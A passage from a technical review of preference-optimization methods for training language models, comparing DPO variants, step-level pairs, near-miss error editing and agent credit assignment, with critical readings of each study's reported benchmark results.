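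Reward-SFT uses only the first half of the separate-targets loss, $-\log\sigma(r(y^+))$, so comparing it with the full loss isolates the effect of the rejected answers. Including them adds 6.2 points in mathematics, but the full loss scores only 1.0 point higher than plain SFT. Lin and Han attribute Reward-SFT's weak result to its tendency to make the rejected answers more likely along with the chosen ones. But plain SFT did this too and still improved the mathematics score. Reward-SFT may instead have stopped learning too early, since its loss gives a chosen answer less weight as that answer becomes more likely.

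That shrinking weight seems to protect the model's other abilities. Reward-SFT avoided the drop on IFEval and did almost as well on Connect Four as the best method, without using any rejected answers. So contrastive methods probably retain other abilities better here because they measure change against a reference model, not because they penalise mistakes.

These differences are small, and they were measured on small models. Lin and Han report the variation between repeated samples but not between repeated training runs. In mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2.1 points, against 1.3 for SFT. The method also needs a stronger model to write the corrections, which a frontier developer may not have. With a weaker corrector, Qwen3-30B-A3B, it still improved the results on competition problems and Connect Four.

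### Evidence that the downward push helps

Squeezing probability towards a model's most probable outputs is harmful if those outputs are wrong, but could be useful if training has already made them good. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, found signs of this benefit in chat models.

One study separately examined the part of the DPO gradient that raises the probability of preferred replies and the part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on UltraFeedback and collected the finished model's replies to prompts from another dataset, HH-RLHF. For checkpoints saved during training, they then calculated whether a small step along each part would have made those final replies more or less likely. They measured this with the inner product of two gradients, where a positive value means that the part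 was moving the model towards producing those replies.

Early in training, the upward part moved the model towards its final replies and the downward part opposed this movement. Around step 3,500 the downward part began to help, and after about step 5,500 the upward part opposed the movement instead. Qwen3-1.7B went through the same reversal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the upward part eventually overfits to the wording of the chosen answers, while the downward part shifts probability to other replies that the improved model already finds likely. That would help DPO generalise to unfamiliar prompts, whereas Ren and Sutherland describe the same mechanism causing damage.

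The score measures movement towards the final replies, whatever their quality, so it can't establish that either part is beneficial. Wang and colleagues therefore removed each part during the period when it scored negatively:

- To remove the downward part early, they trained from the SFT model with the upward part alone, for up to 3,000 steps on Pythia-2.8B and 120 on Qwen3-1.7B.
- To remove the upward part late, they took the ordinary DPO model at step 6,000 (180 for Qwen3-1.7B) and continued with the downward part alone.

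In both cases the model won fewer comparisons than with ordinary DPO. The parts that seemed to pull the wrong way acted as a check on the others. The downward part kept the model from relying too heavily on the chosen texts early on, and the upward part kept it from collapsing later. The ablations didn't rescale the remaining part, so they also changed the overall strength of training.

Another experiment gradually shifted the emphasis from the upward part to the downward part. On Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary DPO won 72.1% of comparisons with the SFT model, while several of these schedules won between 83.6% and 87.9%. On Llama3-8B, DPO won 67.1% and the schedules won between 69.5% and 77.5%. Some of these schedules left out the downward part entirely at the start, so omitting it early does little lasting harm if it is added later. Schedules that kept the downward part dominant for too long made Pythia-2.8B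 worse again.

The reversal also appeared when they drew fresh pairs from the current model before every update, so stale data doesn't explain it. The improvements are less certain than their size suggests, because a language model, GPT-5.5, judged the comparisons with no correction for length, and such judges tend to favor longer replies. All the DPO experiments used general chat prompts, which usually have many acceptable replies that can receive the displaced probability. Far fewer outputs are correct in mathematics, so a late phase dominated by the downward push would be riskier there.

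## Batches that mix whole-answer pairs with step-level pairs

Step-DPO, which Lai and colleagues proposed in 2024, narrows a preference pair to a single step. GPT-4 or a human annotator finds the first wrong step in a failed solution. The prompt then contains the problem and the correct steps before the error, the rejected text is the wrong step, and the chosen text is a correct next step. The steps after the error are not used in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists Step-DPO among methods that use a stronger model to judge steps, and *CPL* (2024) argues that building pairs around the first error explores too few of the possible solutions. Hwang and colleagues had found that most of their gain disappeared when the chosen text was only one step long, and Step-DPO's gains also look small. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested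 Step-DPO on four models and found that scores on GSM8K and MATH changed by between −0.8 and +1.9 points, though they say their figures may differ slightly from the original ones.

### Breaking a correct solution partway through

Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, keep ordinary whole-answer pairs in the training data and add pairs that split at a known point. They don't need GPT-4 or rollouts to locate an error, because they provoke one:

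1. Sample solutions from the SFT model at temperature 1, up to 100 per question, until at least one is correct and one is incorrect. These two form an ordinary pair.
2. Take the correct solution and keep it up to a randomly chosen step.
3. Let the model continue from there at a temperature of 1.1, which rises by 0.05 with each new step to a maximum of 1.4. Repeat until a continuation ends in a wrong answer.
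4. Pair the original solution with the broken one.

In the egg problem used earlier, the kept part might be the first step, 4 × 6 = 24. The original solution then subtracts the three broken eggs and reaches $42, while a continuation sampled at a higher temperature might add them and reach $54.

Dividing every logit by a temperature above 1 before the softmax flattens the probabilities. If the model chooses between a right token with probability 0.90 and a wrong one with probability 0.10, a temperature of 1.1 raises the wrong token's probability to 0.12, and a temperature of 1.4 raises it to 0.17. Over a long continuation, these small increases add up to many more wrong answers. Lu and colleagues raise the temperature gradually because a sudden jump sometimes produced garbled text, which contains no reasoning mistake to learn from.

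This takes much less compute than estimating a value for every step, as per-step DPO does, but it is less precise because it guarantees only that the error comes somewhere after the kept part. The first new step may be correct, and DPO then penalizes it along with the mistake.

The method also assumes that the kept part is correct, which Setlur and colleagues' work gives some reason to doubt. Lu and colleagues discarded solutions in which a step contained a reported error or an apology, then checked 87 of the remaining solutions by hand. Only 2 of the 369 steps in those solutions were wrong, so bad steps inside correct solutions were rare here, at least in solutions that combine text with executable code.

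Some of the rejected continuations contain mistakes that the model would seldom make at its normal sampling temperature. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect is strongest when DPO penalizes text that is already unlikely, so training on these pairs could push probability towards the outputs that were already most likely. Lu and colleagues don't report the log-probabilities that would show whether this happened.

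### Two losses that are really one

For an ordinary pair, Lu and colleagues use the usual DPO loss over both complete solutions, called $\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}$ here.

For a step-level pair, write $f$ for the shared beginning, $e^+$ for the correct ending and $e^-$ for the wrong one. The loss covers only the endings, with the beginning treated as part of the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^+\mid x,f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^+\mid x,f)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(e^-\mid x,f)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(e^-\mid x,f)}\right)\right]$$

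The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$. In practice, they shuffle the two kinds of pairs together, so each kind contributes to the loss in proportion to its number of pairs. They trained their main model on about 12,000 whole-answer pairs and 18,000 step-level pairs. They argue that the whole-answer pairs teach the general form of a solution, while the step-level pairs teach detailed reasoning.

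The second loss looks like a new objective, but it equals the first one applied to the complete solutions, because DPO's pushes on a shared beginning cancel. Write $\Delta$ for the change in log-probability since training began. The margin between the two complete solutions is then

$$\big[\Delta(f)+\Delta(e^+)\big]-\big[\Delta(f)+\Delta(e^-)\big]=\Delta(e^+)-\Delta(e^-)$$

Suppose the shared beginning has lost 3, the correct ending has gained 1 and the wrong ending has lost 2. The complete solutions have changed by −2 and −5, a margin of 3. The endings alone have changed by +1 and −2, which is also a margin of 3. The two margins are equal for any model, so their gradients are equal too, and masking the beginning has no effect.

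Lu and colleagues add a way of building pairs. Two solutions sampled independently usually differ from their first sentence, so little cancels in the DPO loss, and training lowers the probability of sound early steps in the rejected solution. If the two solutions share a beginning, they differ only after the split, so all of the contrast falls there. Xu and colleagues make a related criticism of Step-DPO, describing it as closer to a method of constructing data than to a truly step-wise form of DPO.

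The algebra also suggests a more concrete reason for mixing. In a batch of step-level pairs alone, $\Delta(f)$ drops out of every pair that keeps a shared beginning, so those pairs don't directly train how the model starts a solution. The probability of a good opening could rise or fall without affecting their loss. Whole-answer pairs do train the opening, because it usually differs between the two solutions.

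The cancellation depends on the loss. An SFT term on the complete chosen solution raises the probability of the shared beginning, while the same term on the ending alone does not. Lin and Han's separate targets also prevent the cancellation, because the upward and downward pushes have different weights. Masking would therefore make a difference with either of these losses.

### How much the mixture helped

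Lu and colleagues compared the mixture with ordinary DPO, both on the same whole-answer pairs and on a larger set the same size as the mixture. The table shows percentage accuracy for three models built on Mistral-7B and one built on InternLM2-20B.

| Starting model | Test | SFT | DPO | DPO, equal data | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues' own Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 76.8 | 78.8 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
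| | MATH | 43.2 | 45.1 | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 77.7 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| | MATH | 28.2 | 28.7 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 78.1 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| | MATH | 39.3 | 42.9 | 41.1 | 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | GSM8K | 86.4 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| | MATH | 55.8 | 57.6 | 57.5 | 58.1 |

The mixture scored highest in every row. Its clearest lead is 2.0 points on MATH with their own model, or 100 of the 5,000 test problems. On MetaMath-Mistral-7B, it leads equal-data DPO by 0.3 points on each test, or about 15 problems on MATH and 4 on GSM8K. They trained that model with $\beta=0.5$ instead of the 0.1 they used elsewhere, and it writes solutions in ordinary language without code. Either difference might explain the smaller gain.

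The equal-data control strengthens the study by matching the number of pairs from each dataset as well as the total, so the mixture's lead doesn't come simply from having more pairs. But the control's results also show that these comparisons are unstable. For MathCoder-Mistral-7B, adding more ordinary pairs lowered MATH accuracy by 1.8 points. The mixture beat the control by 2.2 points but the smaller DPO run by only 0.4, so most of its lead over the control comes from this drop.

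All the tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token. This removes randomness from how answers are generated, but it gives only one answer per problem, so there are no pass@k results. Results could still vary between training runs, and Lu and colleagues report no error bars because repeating the training would have taken too much compute.

They also report no run with only step-level pairs, so their reason for mixing remains untested. Step-level pairs alone might have done as well, or better. Nor did they separate the effects of the shared beginning and the raised temperature. Ordinary pairs whose rejected solutions all came from high-temperature sampling would have been a useful comparison.

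As further evidence, they color the tokens of several wrong solutions by how much training changed each token's log-probability. One solution computes "4 less than a dozen" as 4 × (12 − 4), and the coloring highlights this error for the mixture but not for ordinary DPO. According to the captions, darker tokens have a higher reward, which would mean that training made the mistake *more* likely, but the sign is probably reversed. A few selected examples can't establish that the model assigns credit better in general. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) still describes the method as enabling more precise credit assignment with strong results across open models, which is generous given the results on MetaMath-Mistral-7B.

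### Weighting the steps inside a whole-answer pair

Xu and colleagues combine the two levels of detail in a different way. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, keeps whole-answer pairs but gives each step its own weight in the gradient. A separate model, called a process reward model, scores every step between 0 and 1. Write $r_i$ for the score of step $i$. The weights are

$$\alpha_i^+=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}},\qquad \alpha_i^-=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}$$

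for the chosen and rejected solutions respectively, and $\gamma$ controls how much the scores matter. Good steps in the chosen solution get a stronger upward push, and bad steps in the rejected solution get a stronger downward push.

To train the reward model, Xu and colleagues sample 32 solutions per problem and label every step 1 if its solution is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. This mislabels many steps, but the labels are informative on average because a sound step tends to appear in more of the correct solutions. Using extra rollouts to estimate the labels more accurately changed the reward model's usefulness by only about one percentage point.

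At their setting of $\gamma=0.5$, the weights within a solution vary surprisingly little. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so the largest weight is at most $e^{0.5}\approx1.65$ times the smallest. Suppose the four steps of the wrong egg solution score 0.8, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. Their weights are then 0.20, 0.22, 0.29 and 0.29, so the penalty on the correct multiplication at the start is still over two-thirds as large as the penalty on the mistake.

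The weights in a solution also add up to 1, whereas ordinary DPO gives every step a weight of 1. Xu and colleagues say that their method becomes ordinary DPO as $\gamma$ approaches zero, but their formula would still divide each solution's contribution by its number of steps. Long solutions therefore lose the extra influence they have in ordinary DPO. Some of the method's benefit could come from this change rather than from identifying bad steps.

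Both groups tested MetaMath-Mistral-7B from the same starting scores, which allows a rough comparison.

| Training | Source | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond SFT | Both | 77.7 | 28.2 |
| Ordinary DPO | Xu and colleagues | 70.7 | 24.8 |
| Ordinary DPO, equal data | Lu and colleagues | 81.4 | 29.0 |
| Step-DPO | Xu and colleagues | 79.6 | 28.9 |
| Mixture | Lu and colleagues | 81.7 | 29.3 |
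| Full-Step-DPO | Xu and colleagues | 81.4 | 30.5 |

The largest difference is between the two versions of ordinary DPO, which are more than 10 points apart on GSM8K. Lu and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-7}$ with $\beta=0.5$. Xu and colleagues list a learning rate five times as high and a $\beta$ of 0.05 for preference training. Their ordinary DPO did even worse on Qwen2-7B-SFT, where GSM8K accuracy fell from 88.3% to 27.3%, and a baseline this weak makes a refinement of DPO look better than it is. Since Yu and colleagues gained almost 11 points on MATH with ordinary DPO, this drop probably reflects the settings or the pairs more than a general limit of whole-answer contrast.

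The comparison with the untrained models is more reliable. Full-Step-DPO improved all four on both tests, by 1.0 to 3.7 points. The reward model that scored the steps was built from Qwen2-7B-SFT, the strongest of the four. The gains were larger on the two weaker models, for which the step scores carried information from a model better at math.

*MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) weights individual tokens when training on instructions that contain many requirements. The chosen answer responds to the full instruction, and the rejected answer responds to a version with some requirements removed. Each token's weight depends on how uncertain the model is under the two instructions. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on instructions it wrote itself raised its score on ComplexBench, which tests instructions with many requirements, from 61.5 to 66.0. That comparison doesn't separate the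 effect of the weights from that of the pairs.

With weights of this kind, training can change the probability of a beginning that both answers share, because its terms no longer necessarily cancel. Suppose the correct egg solution shares its first two steps with the wrong one, and its four steps score 0.8, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.95. Under Full-Step-DPO, the shared first step gets a weight of 0.24 in the chosen solution and 0.20 in the rejected one, so training pushes its probability up slightly. In *MuSC*, a shared token has reciprocal weights in the two answers. If these are 0.8 in the chosen answer and 1.25 in the rejected one, training pushes the token's probability down. By the published formula, this happens to tokens about which the model is *more* certain under the full instruction, which seems to be the wrong way round.

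### Agents: whole runs, single actions and groups of actions

An agent's run can take dozens of actions, which makes credit assignment harder than in a short mathematical solution. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, describe a trade-off. Comparing whole runs gives a stable signal but doesn't show which part of the run decided the outcome. Comparing single actions gives a more specific signal, but it is noisy because each action's value is estimated from only a few rollouts.

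Estimates from a few rollouts can be very noisy. Suppose one action leads to success 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and a developer estimates each success rate from five rollouts. The worse action will look better about 17% of the time, and the two will tie another 20% of the time.

Gao and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Preference Learning (HPL), adds an intermediate level, a group of consecutive actions that complete a small part of the task. In one test, the agent had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. An agent trained only with step-level pairs found a mug and put it straight into the cabinet, while the HPL agent first cooled it in the fridge. Going to the fridge has little value unless the agent then cools the mug there, so a single action is a poor unit for learning this behavior.

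The training data starts with successful runs by GPT-4o, which also serve as examples for an initial SFT stage. Gao and colleagues then build three kinds of pairs, with GPT-4o's actions as the chosen text and the SFT model's as the rejected text:

- *Whole runs*: GPT-4o's complete run against a worse run by the model.
- *Steps*: the rest of GPT-4o's run from some point against the model's own continuation from the same point.
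- *Groups*: a short sequence of GPT-4o's actions against a sequence of the same length by the model, from the same point.

The total loss is the sum of an SFT loss and one DPO loss for each kind of pair. The step-level loss has the same structure as Lu and colleagues' loss, so the beginning shared by the two samples in a pair cancels here too. The group-level loss makes a bigger change. It cuts off everything after the group, so the model is not rewarded or penalized for later actions unrelated to that part of the task.

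Grouping helps because several different actions usually change the outcome more than one does. It does not make an individual estimate more precise, since each group still gets only five rollouts. But if one group leads to success 90% of the time and another 30%, five rollouts from each will rank them wrongly less than 1% of the time.

Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that group-level pairs reduce variance while adding only a small bias, but it doesn't apply to their experiments. The group length it requires is

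$$k=\left\lceil\log_\gamma\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon}{2\beta R_{\max}}\right\rceil$$

where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated bias, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is now a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. They say that $\gamma$ should be close to 1 in these tasks, because the only reward comes at the end. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.1$, $R_{\max}=1$ and their $\beta$ of 0.3, a group would need 637 actions. Their longest runs stop after 30 turns.

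The experiments are more persuasive. They cover ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), WebShop (finding and buying products) and InterCode-SQL (answering questions from a database). The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over three random seeds. The last column averages six measures, including two reward scores not shown in the table.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop success | SQL success | Average |
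|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 67.6 | 73.6 | 31.8 | 65.2 | 60.9 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 71.4 | 72.6 | 33.5 | 66.3 | 62.2 |
| DPO on whole runs | 72.6 | 77.9 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| DPO on steps | 73.1 | 78.1 | 33.7 | 67.2 | 63.8 |
| HPL | 82.6 | 84.1 | 35.2 | 68.5 | 67.3 |

Whole-run and step-level DPO are effectively tied, and both beat rejection fine-tuning by less than two points. HPL beats step-level DPO by 3.5 points, and about three-quarters of this lead comes from ALFWorld. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, HPL leads by almost four points.

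For these results, GPT-4o divided the runs into meaningful groups. Cutting them into blocks of three actions instead gave the larger model an average of 66.3, so most of its benefit didn't depend on GPT-4o's grouping. With the smaller model, blocks of three gave 56.7, compared with 59.4 for GPT-4o's groups, and dividing each run into three equal parts gave 58.5.

Unlike Lu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues don't include an equal-data control. For the smaller model on ALFWorld, they list about 221,000 model calls for building the group pairs and another 750,000 or so for the step-level pairs. Some of HPL's advantage may come from this extra supervision.

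### A curriculum for the group pairs

HPL also controls when the model sees each group pair. Gao and colleagues sort the pairs into a three-by-three grid, by the length of the group and by the gap between the two estimated values. A large gap means an easy pair. Training then has three phases:

1. Only short groups with a large gap.
2. The same pairs, plus short groups with a medium gap and medium-length groups with a large gap.
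3. All nine cells of the grid.

The table shows the average score when they removed parts of this curriculum.

| Order of group pairs | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| All together from the start | 57.6 | 65.3 |
| Ordered by length only | 57.5 | 66.7 |
| Ordered by gap only | 58.3 | 66.9 |
| Ordered by both | 58.7 | 67.8 |

Even without a curriculum, the mixture scored about 2.1 points above step-level DPO on the small model and 1.5 points above it on the large one. The full curriculum added 1.2 and 2.5 points, respectively. These ablations have no error bars, and HPL's averages varied by about half a point between seeds in the main experiment, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

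Gao and colleagues attribute the benefit to learning simple skills before complex ones. Another possible explanation is that the first phase contains the most trustworthy pairs, since a large estimated gap is less likely to be due to chance. Ordering by gap alone did better than ordering by length alone on both models, which fits this explanation, but the differences are small.

A separate ablation removed one DPO loss at a time from the larger model's training. Each removal lowered performance, and removing the group-level loss lowered it most on all three benchmarks. This is better evidence for mixing than Lu and colleagues provide, because it suggests that whole-run and step-level pairs still help when group pairs are present. It doesn't show how well group pairs would work without the other two.

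### Mixing the pairs or training in sequence

A developer with both kinds of pairs can also train on one kind and then the other. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) takes this approach and argues that mixing them would give the model conflicting signals.

CU-DPO separates the choice of a strategy from its execution. For each of 450 mathematics problems, the model writes eight solutions, each with a different strategy, such as working backwards or checking numerical cases. A language model scores each solution from 0 to 1. The first phase of DPO pairs the best solution with each of the others. The second phase compares solutions that mostly use the same strategy, typically an original with an improved version. A third phase can then add Step-DPO, with step labels from an automatic process reward model.

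The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on three sets of problems.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 42.1 | 38.5 |
| Step-DPO | 66.8 | 44.3 | 40.1 |
| CU-DPO | 69.8 | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9 | 51.2 | 46.3 |

The combination did best here and on all six other models. Its average gain of 8.2 points almost equals the sum of the separate gains, 6.0 for CU-DPO and 2.1 for Step-DPO, so models seem to learn mostly different things from the two kinds of training. However, each test set has only 150 problems, so the final phase added three or four correct answers per set. The combined model also trained for longer and on more pairs, and Ganguly and colleagues' control showed that extra training alone can account for part of such a gain.

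The case for training in sequence is that preference pairs drawn from several ranked strategies can conflict. Suppose strategy A is best for a problem, B is second and C is third. A pair that prefers A to B lowers the probability of B, while a pair that prefers B to C raises it. With eight strategies, only 7 of the 28 possible pairs include the best one, and Mohsin and colleagues conclude that the other 75% of updates give contradictory signals.

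A model can satisfy both pairs by ranking A above B and B above C, which is how learning from comparisons normally works, so "contradictory" overstates the problem. Mohsin and colleagues rely on this when they prove that, at the optimum, differences in reward match differences in score for every pair. Their argument shows that many comparisons are inefficient for finding the single best strategy, not that they are incompatible.

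For step-level pairs, they argue that the updates don't change the choice of strategy, because both texts are identical up to the step in question. This holds for the direct effect of the loss, where the shared beginning again cancels out. But if the two kinds of pairs affect separate things, which would explain why their gains add up, then shuffling them together can't create a conflict either, and the main reason for keeping the phases apart disappears.

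In a real model, the phases interact through shared parameters, so their order could help or hurt. Later training might erode what an earlier phase taught, since the later pairs don't reinforce it. A mixed batch keeps both signals present throughout training. But Mohsin and colleagues argue that correcting individual steps helps little while the model is still choosing the wrong strategy, which favors teaching strategy first.

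They tried to test this by dividing the 450 training problems according to how much the choice of strategy mattered. As they had predicted, Step-DPO alone gained less on the problems where strategy mattered most (2.1 points) than on the others (3.8 points). But adding Step-DPO after CU-DPO gained nearly the same amount in both groups (2.3 and 2.6 points).

None of the four conditions in their comparison shuffles all the pairs into one phase or reverses the order. HPL's curriculum is the closest available evidence that order matters, but it orders only the group pairs, by length and difficulty, and keeps the whole-run and step-level losses active throughout. Its gains therefore support introducing harder pairs gradually within a mixture, not separate phases for whole answers and steps.

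## Wrong answers that are nearly right

Lu and colleagues produced step-level errors by raising the sampling temperature partway through a correct solution, which leaves the kind and place of the mistake to chance. A developer can also deliberately write a mistake into a correct solution. This produces a near-miss, an incorrect output that differs from a correct one in a small but decisive way. The error is almost the only difference between the two outputs, whereas separately sampled solutions also differ in many other ways.

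### Editing a correct step

In *Subtle Errors Matter*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) describe a method of this kind called RISE, and they published a revised version as *Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2025). It works as follows:

1. The model writes five solutions to each of about 9,000 mathematics problems. About 4,500 problems get both correct and incorrect solutions, and one of each forms a whole-answer pair.
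2. The same model then edits each step of the correct solution. Its instructions name a type of error to introduce and tell it not to mention the error. An edit changes only about ten tokens.
3. A filter removes edits that change too much of the step. One edited step per problem goes into the training data for Qwen2 models, and three for Llama models.
4. DPO trains the model on the whole-answer pairs and the edited steps together. For an edited step, the prompt includes the correct steps before it.

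In the egg problem, a correct step might be "So there are 24 − 3 = 21 eggs for sale." The table shows how each of the five types of error could change it.

| Inserted error | Edited step |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | So there are 24 − 3 = 19 eggs for sale. |
| Wrong substitution | So there are 24 − 6 = 18 eggs for sale. |
| Missing term | So there are 24 eggs for sale. |
| Wrong order | So there are 3 − 24 = −21 eggs for sale. |
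| Wrong symbol | So there are 24 + 3 = 27 eggs for sale. |

In the first row, the correct and edited steps are identical up to the equals sign, so DPO's gradient terms for that part cancel. Most of the contrast is then between 21 and 19. The method doesn't need rollouts or a stronger model to find the error, because almost any change to a number or symbol makes a correct step wrong.

Because such similar pairs can drag down the probability of the correct text, Xu, Yu and colleagues add an SFT term that applies only when the chosen text has become less likely than it was under the reference model:

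$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{edited}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{whole}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}\big[\pi_\theta(y^+)<\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)\big]\log\pi_\theta(y^+)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For the smaller models, $\lambda=0.05$ and $\beta=0.4$. As written, DPO at first raises the probability of the chosen text with a strength of $0.4\times0.5=0.2$, and the SFT term adds a quarter to that. At a margin of 5, DPO's strength drops to 0.048, and the SFT term roughly doubles it. The SFT term therefore matters most late in training, if the chosen text is still below its starting probability.

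### What the edited pairs added

The table shows percentage accuracy for two models, with parts of the method removed. The SFT row comes from a separate experiment that used the same chosen solutions as RISE.

| Training | Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2-7B, MATH | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 48.3 |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 87.8 | 59.1 | – | – |
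| Whole-answer pairs only | 88.3 | 58.2 | 86.8 | 49.9 |
| Edited steps only | 88.0 | 58.1 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| Both, without the SFT term | 88.2 | 59.4 | 87.4 | 50.7 |
| Both, with the SFT term | 88.4 | 59.9 | 87.9 | 51.0 |

Training Qwen2-7B on either kind of pair raised its accuracy on MATH from 52.2% to about 58%, and training on both raised it to 59.9%. The gain over whole-answer pairs alone is 1.7 points, or 85 of the 5,000 test problems. However, the combined run used twice as many pairs as either kind alone, and there is no equal-data control like the one for Step-Controlled DPO.

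Plain SFT on the chosen solutions did better on MATH than either kind of pair alone, and scored only 0.8 points below the full RISE method. As in code infilling, training without rejected text produced most of the improvement on the target task. The methods differed more on other tasks. SFT lowered accuracy on HumanEval from 43.9% to 31.1%, while RISE raised it to 47.5%. On a set of logic puzzles, SFT lowered accuracy from 21.5% to 12.5%, while RISE raised it to 23.2%. Lin and Han's results suggest that RISE could have avoided these losses because it measures change against a reference model, but the RISE experiments don't separate that from the effect of the rejected text.

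Adding more edited steps lowered Qwen2-7B's scores on both tests. Llama-3.1-8B did best with three edited steps per problem, which Xu, Yu and colleagues connect to its longer solutions. Sampling more solutions also hurt performance, even though it added more problems to the training set. The researchers suggest that the extra problems were ones the model almost always got right or almost always got wrong.

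The type of error inserted made little difference. A random mix of types gave 59.9% on MATH, mixes dominated by one type gave 58.6% to 59.0%, and an instruction to introduce an error of any type gave 59.7%. So developers may not need to catalogue a model's mistakes before inserting errors.

RISE's advantage over ordinary DPO was smaller on a stronger model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 74.4% on MATH, ordinary DPO reached 75.00% and RISE 75.06%, a difference of three problems. RISE added 1.0 point to Qwen2-72B's MATH score, but Step-DPO added 2.0.

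### Which errors became rarer

Xu, Yu and colleagues also checked whether the inserted errors became less common. They gave GPT-4o each problem, the model's solution and the reference answer, and had it find and classify the first error. Its classification was right in 46 of 50 cases checked by hand, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 81% to 97%.

Wrong calculations made up about 60% of untrained Qwen2-7B's errors on MATH, or roughly 1,400 of its 2,390 wrong answers. The five error types together accounted for about 75%. Two other untrained models had more varied errors, shown here as percentages of each model's total.

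| First error | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 33.5 | 27.0 |
| Wrong substitution | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| Missing term | 6.5 | 9.4 |
| Wrong order | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Wrong symbol | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Other, mainly misunderstandings | 29.0 | 33.6 |

After ordinary DPO, Qwen2-7B gave about 300 fewer wrong answers. It did not make fewer substitution errors or leave out fewer terms, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from better calculation. RISE reduced all three types of error. The model misunderstood problems or concepts more often after both methods, though the increase was slightly smaller with RISE.

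This is better evidence about particular mistakes than an accuracy score, and it fits the idea that contrasting a specific error makes that kind of error rarer. The increase in misunderstandings is harder to interpret, because the count can't show whether training made the models worse at understanding problems. GPT-4o recorded only the first error in each solution, so if a model stopped making an early slip, a misunderstanding later in the solution could become the first error.

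### Subtracting a model trained on wrong answers

In a 1970 thesis on how programs could learn concepts from examples, Patrick Winston argued that near-misses are valuable. Hamdan and Yuret (2025) return to that idea in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, using multiple-choice questions, and report a much larger effect than the one in RISE.

They train two copies of a language model separately, both with ordinary SFT. The positive copy learns from questions paired with correct answers, and the negative copy from questions paired with incorrect ones. To answer a new question, the combined system, called Likra, scores each option by its log-likelihood under the positive copy minus its log-likelihood under the negative copy:

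$$\text{score}(y)=\log p^{+}(y\mid x)-\log p^{-}(y\mid x)$$

One training question asks which substance is a compound. With invented numbers, the scores might look like this:

| Option | Positive copy | Negative copy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table salt (correct) | −4.0 | −5.0 | +1.0 |
| Salt water | −3.8 | −3.5 | −0.3 |
| Sodium | −6.0 | −5.6 | −0.4 |

The positive copy alone would rank salt water first. The negative copy gives salt water an even higher likelihood, so subtracting its scores puts table salt first.

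Hamdan and Yuret tested this mainly with Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Accuracy was 60.0% before training, 66.3% with SFT on correct answers, and 81.2% with Likra. Most of Likra's gain came between 64 and 256 incorrect examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points in eight training updates, while doubling the number of correct examples added less than one point on average. They estimate that an extra incorrect example could raise accuracy ten times as much as an extra correct one in this phase, but the ratio may not hold throughout training.

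They then varied the type of wrong answer. The negative copy learned from wrong options for the same question, wrong options from other ARC questions, or unrelated text from another test. Even unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, but more plausible wrong answers helped more. Wrong options for the same question helped more than those from other ARC questions, even though both would share any recognizable style that test writers use for wrong options. This suggests that the negative copy learned something about science and not only that style.

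The positive examples were largely unnecessary, since replacing the positive copy with the untrained model gave a similar learning curve. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a few hundred wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so the knowledge must already have been in the model, hidden by the probability it gave to other plausible answers. On new questions, training had barely lowered the likelihood of plausible wrong answers in the positive copy. In the negative copy, it had sharply raised the likelihood of those answers and lowered the likelihood of the correct ones, which that copy had never seen in training.

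### Choosing an answer and writing one

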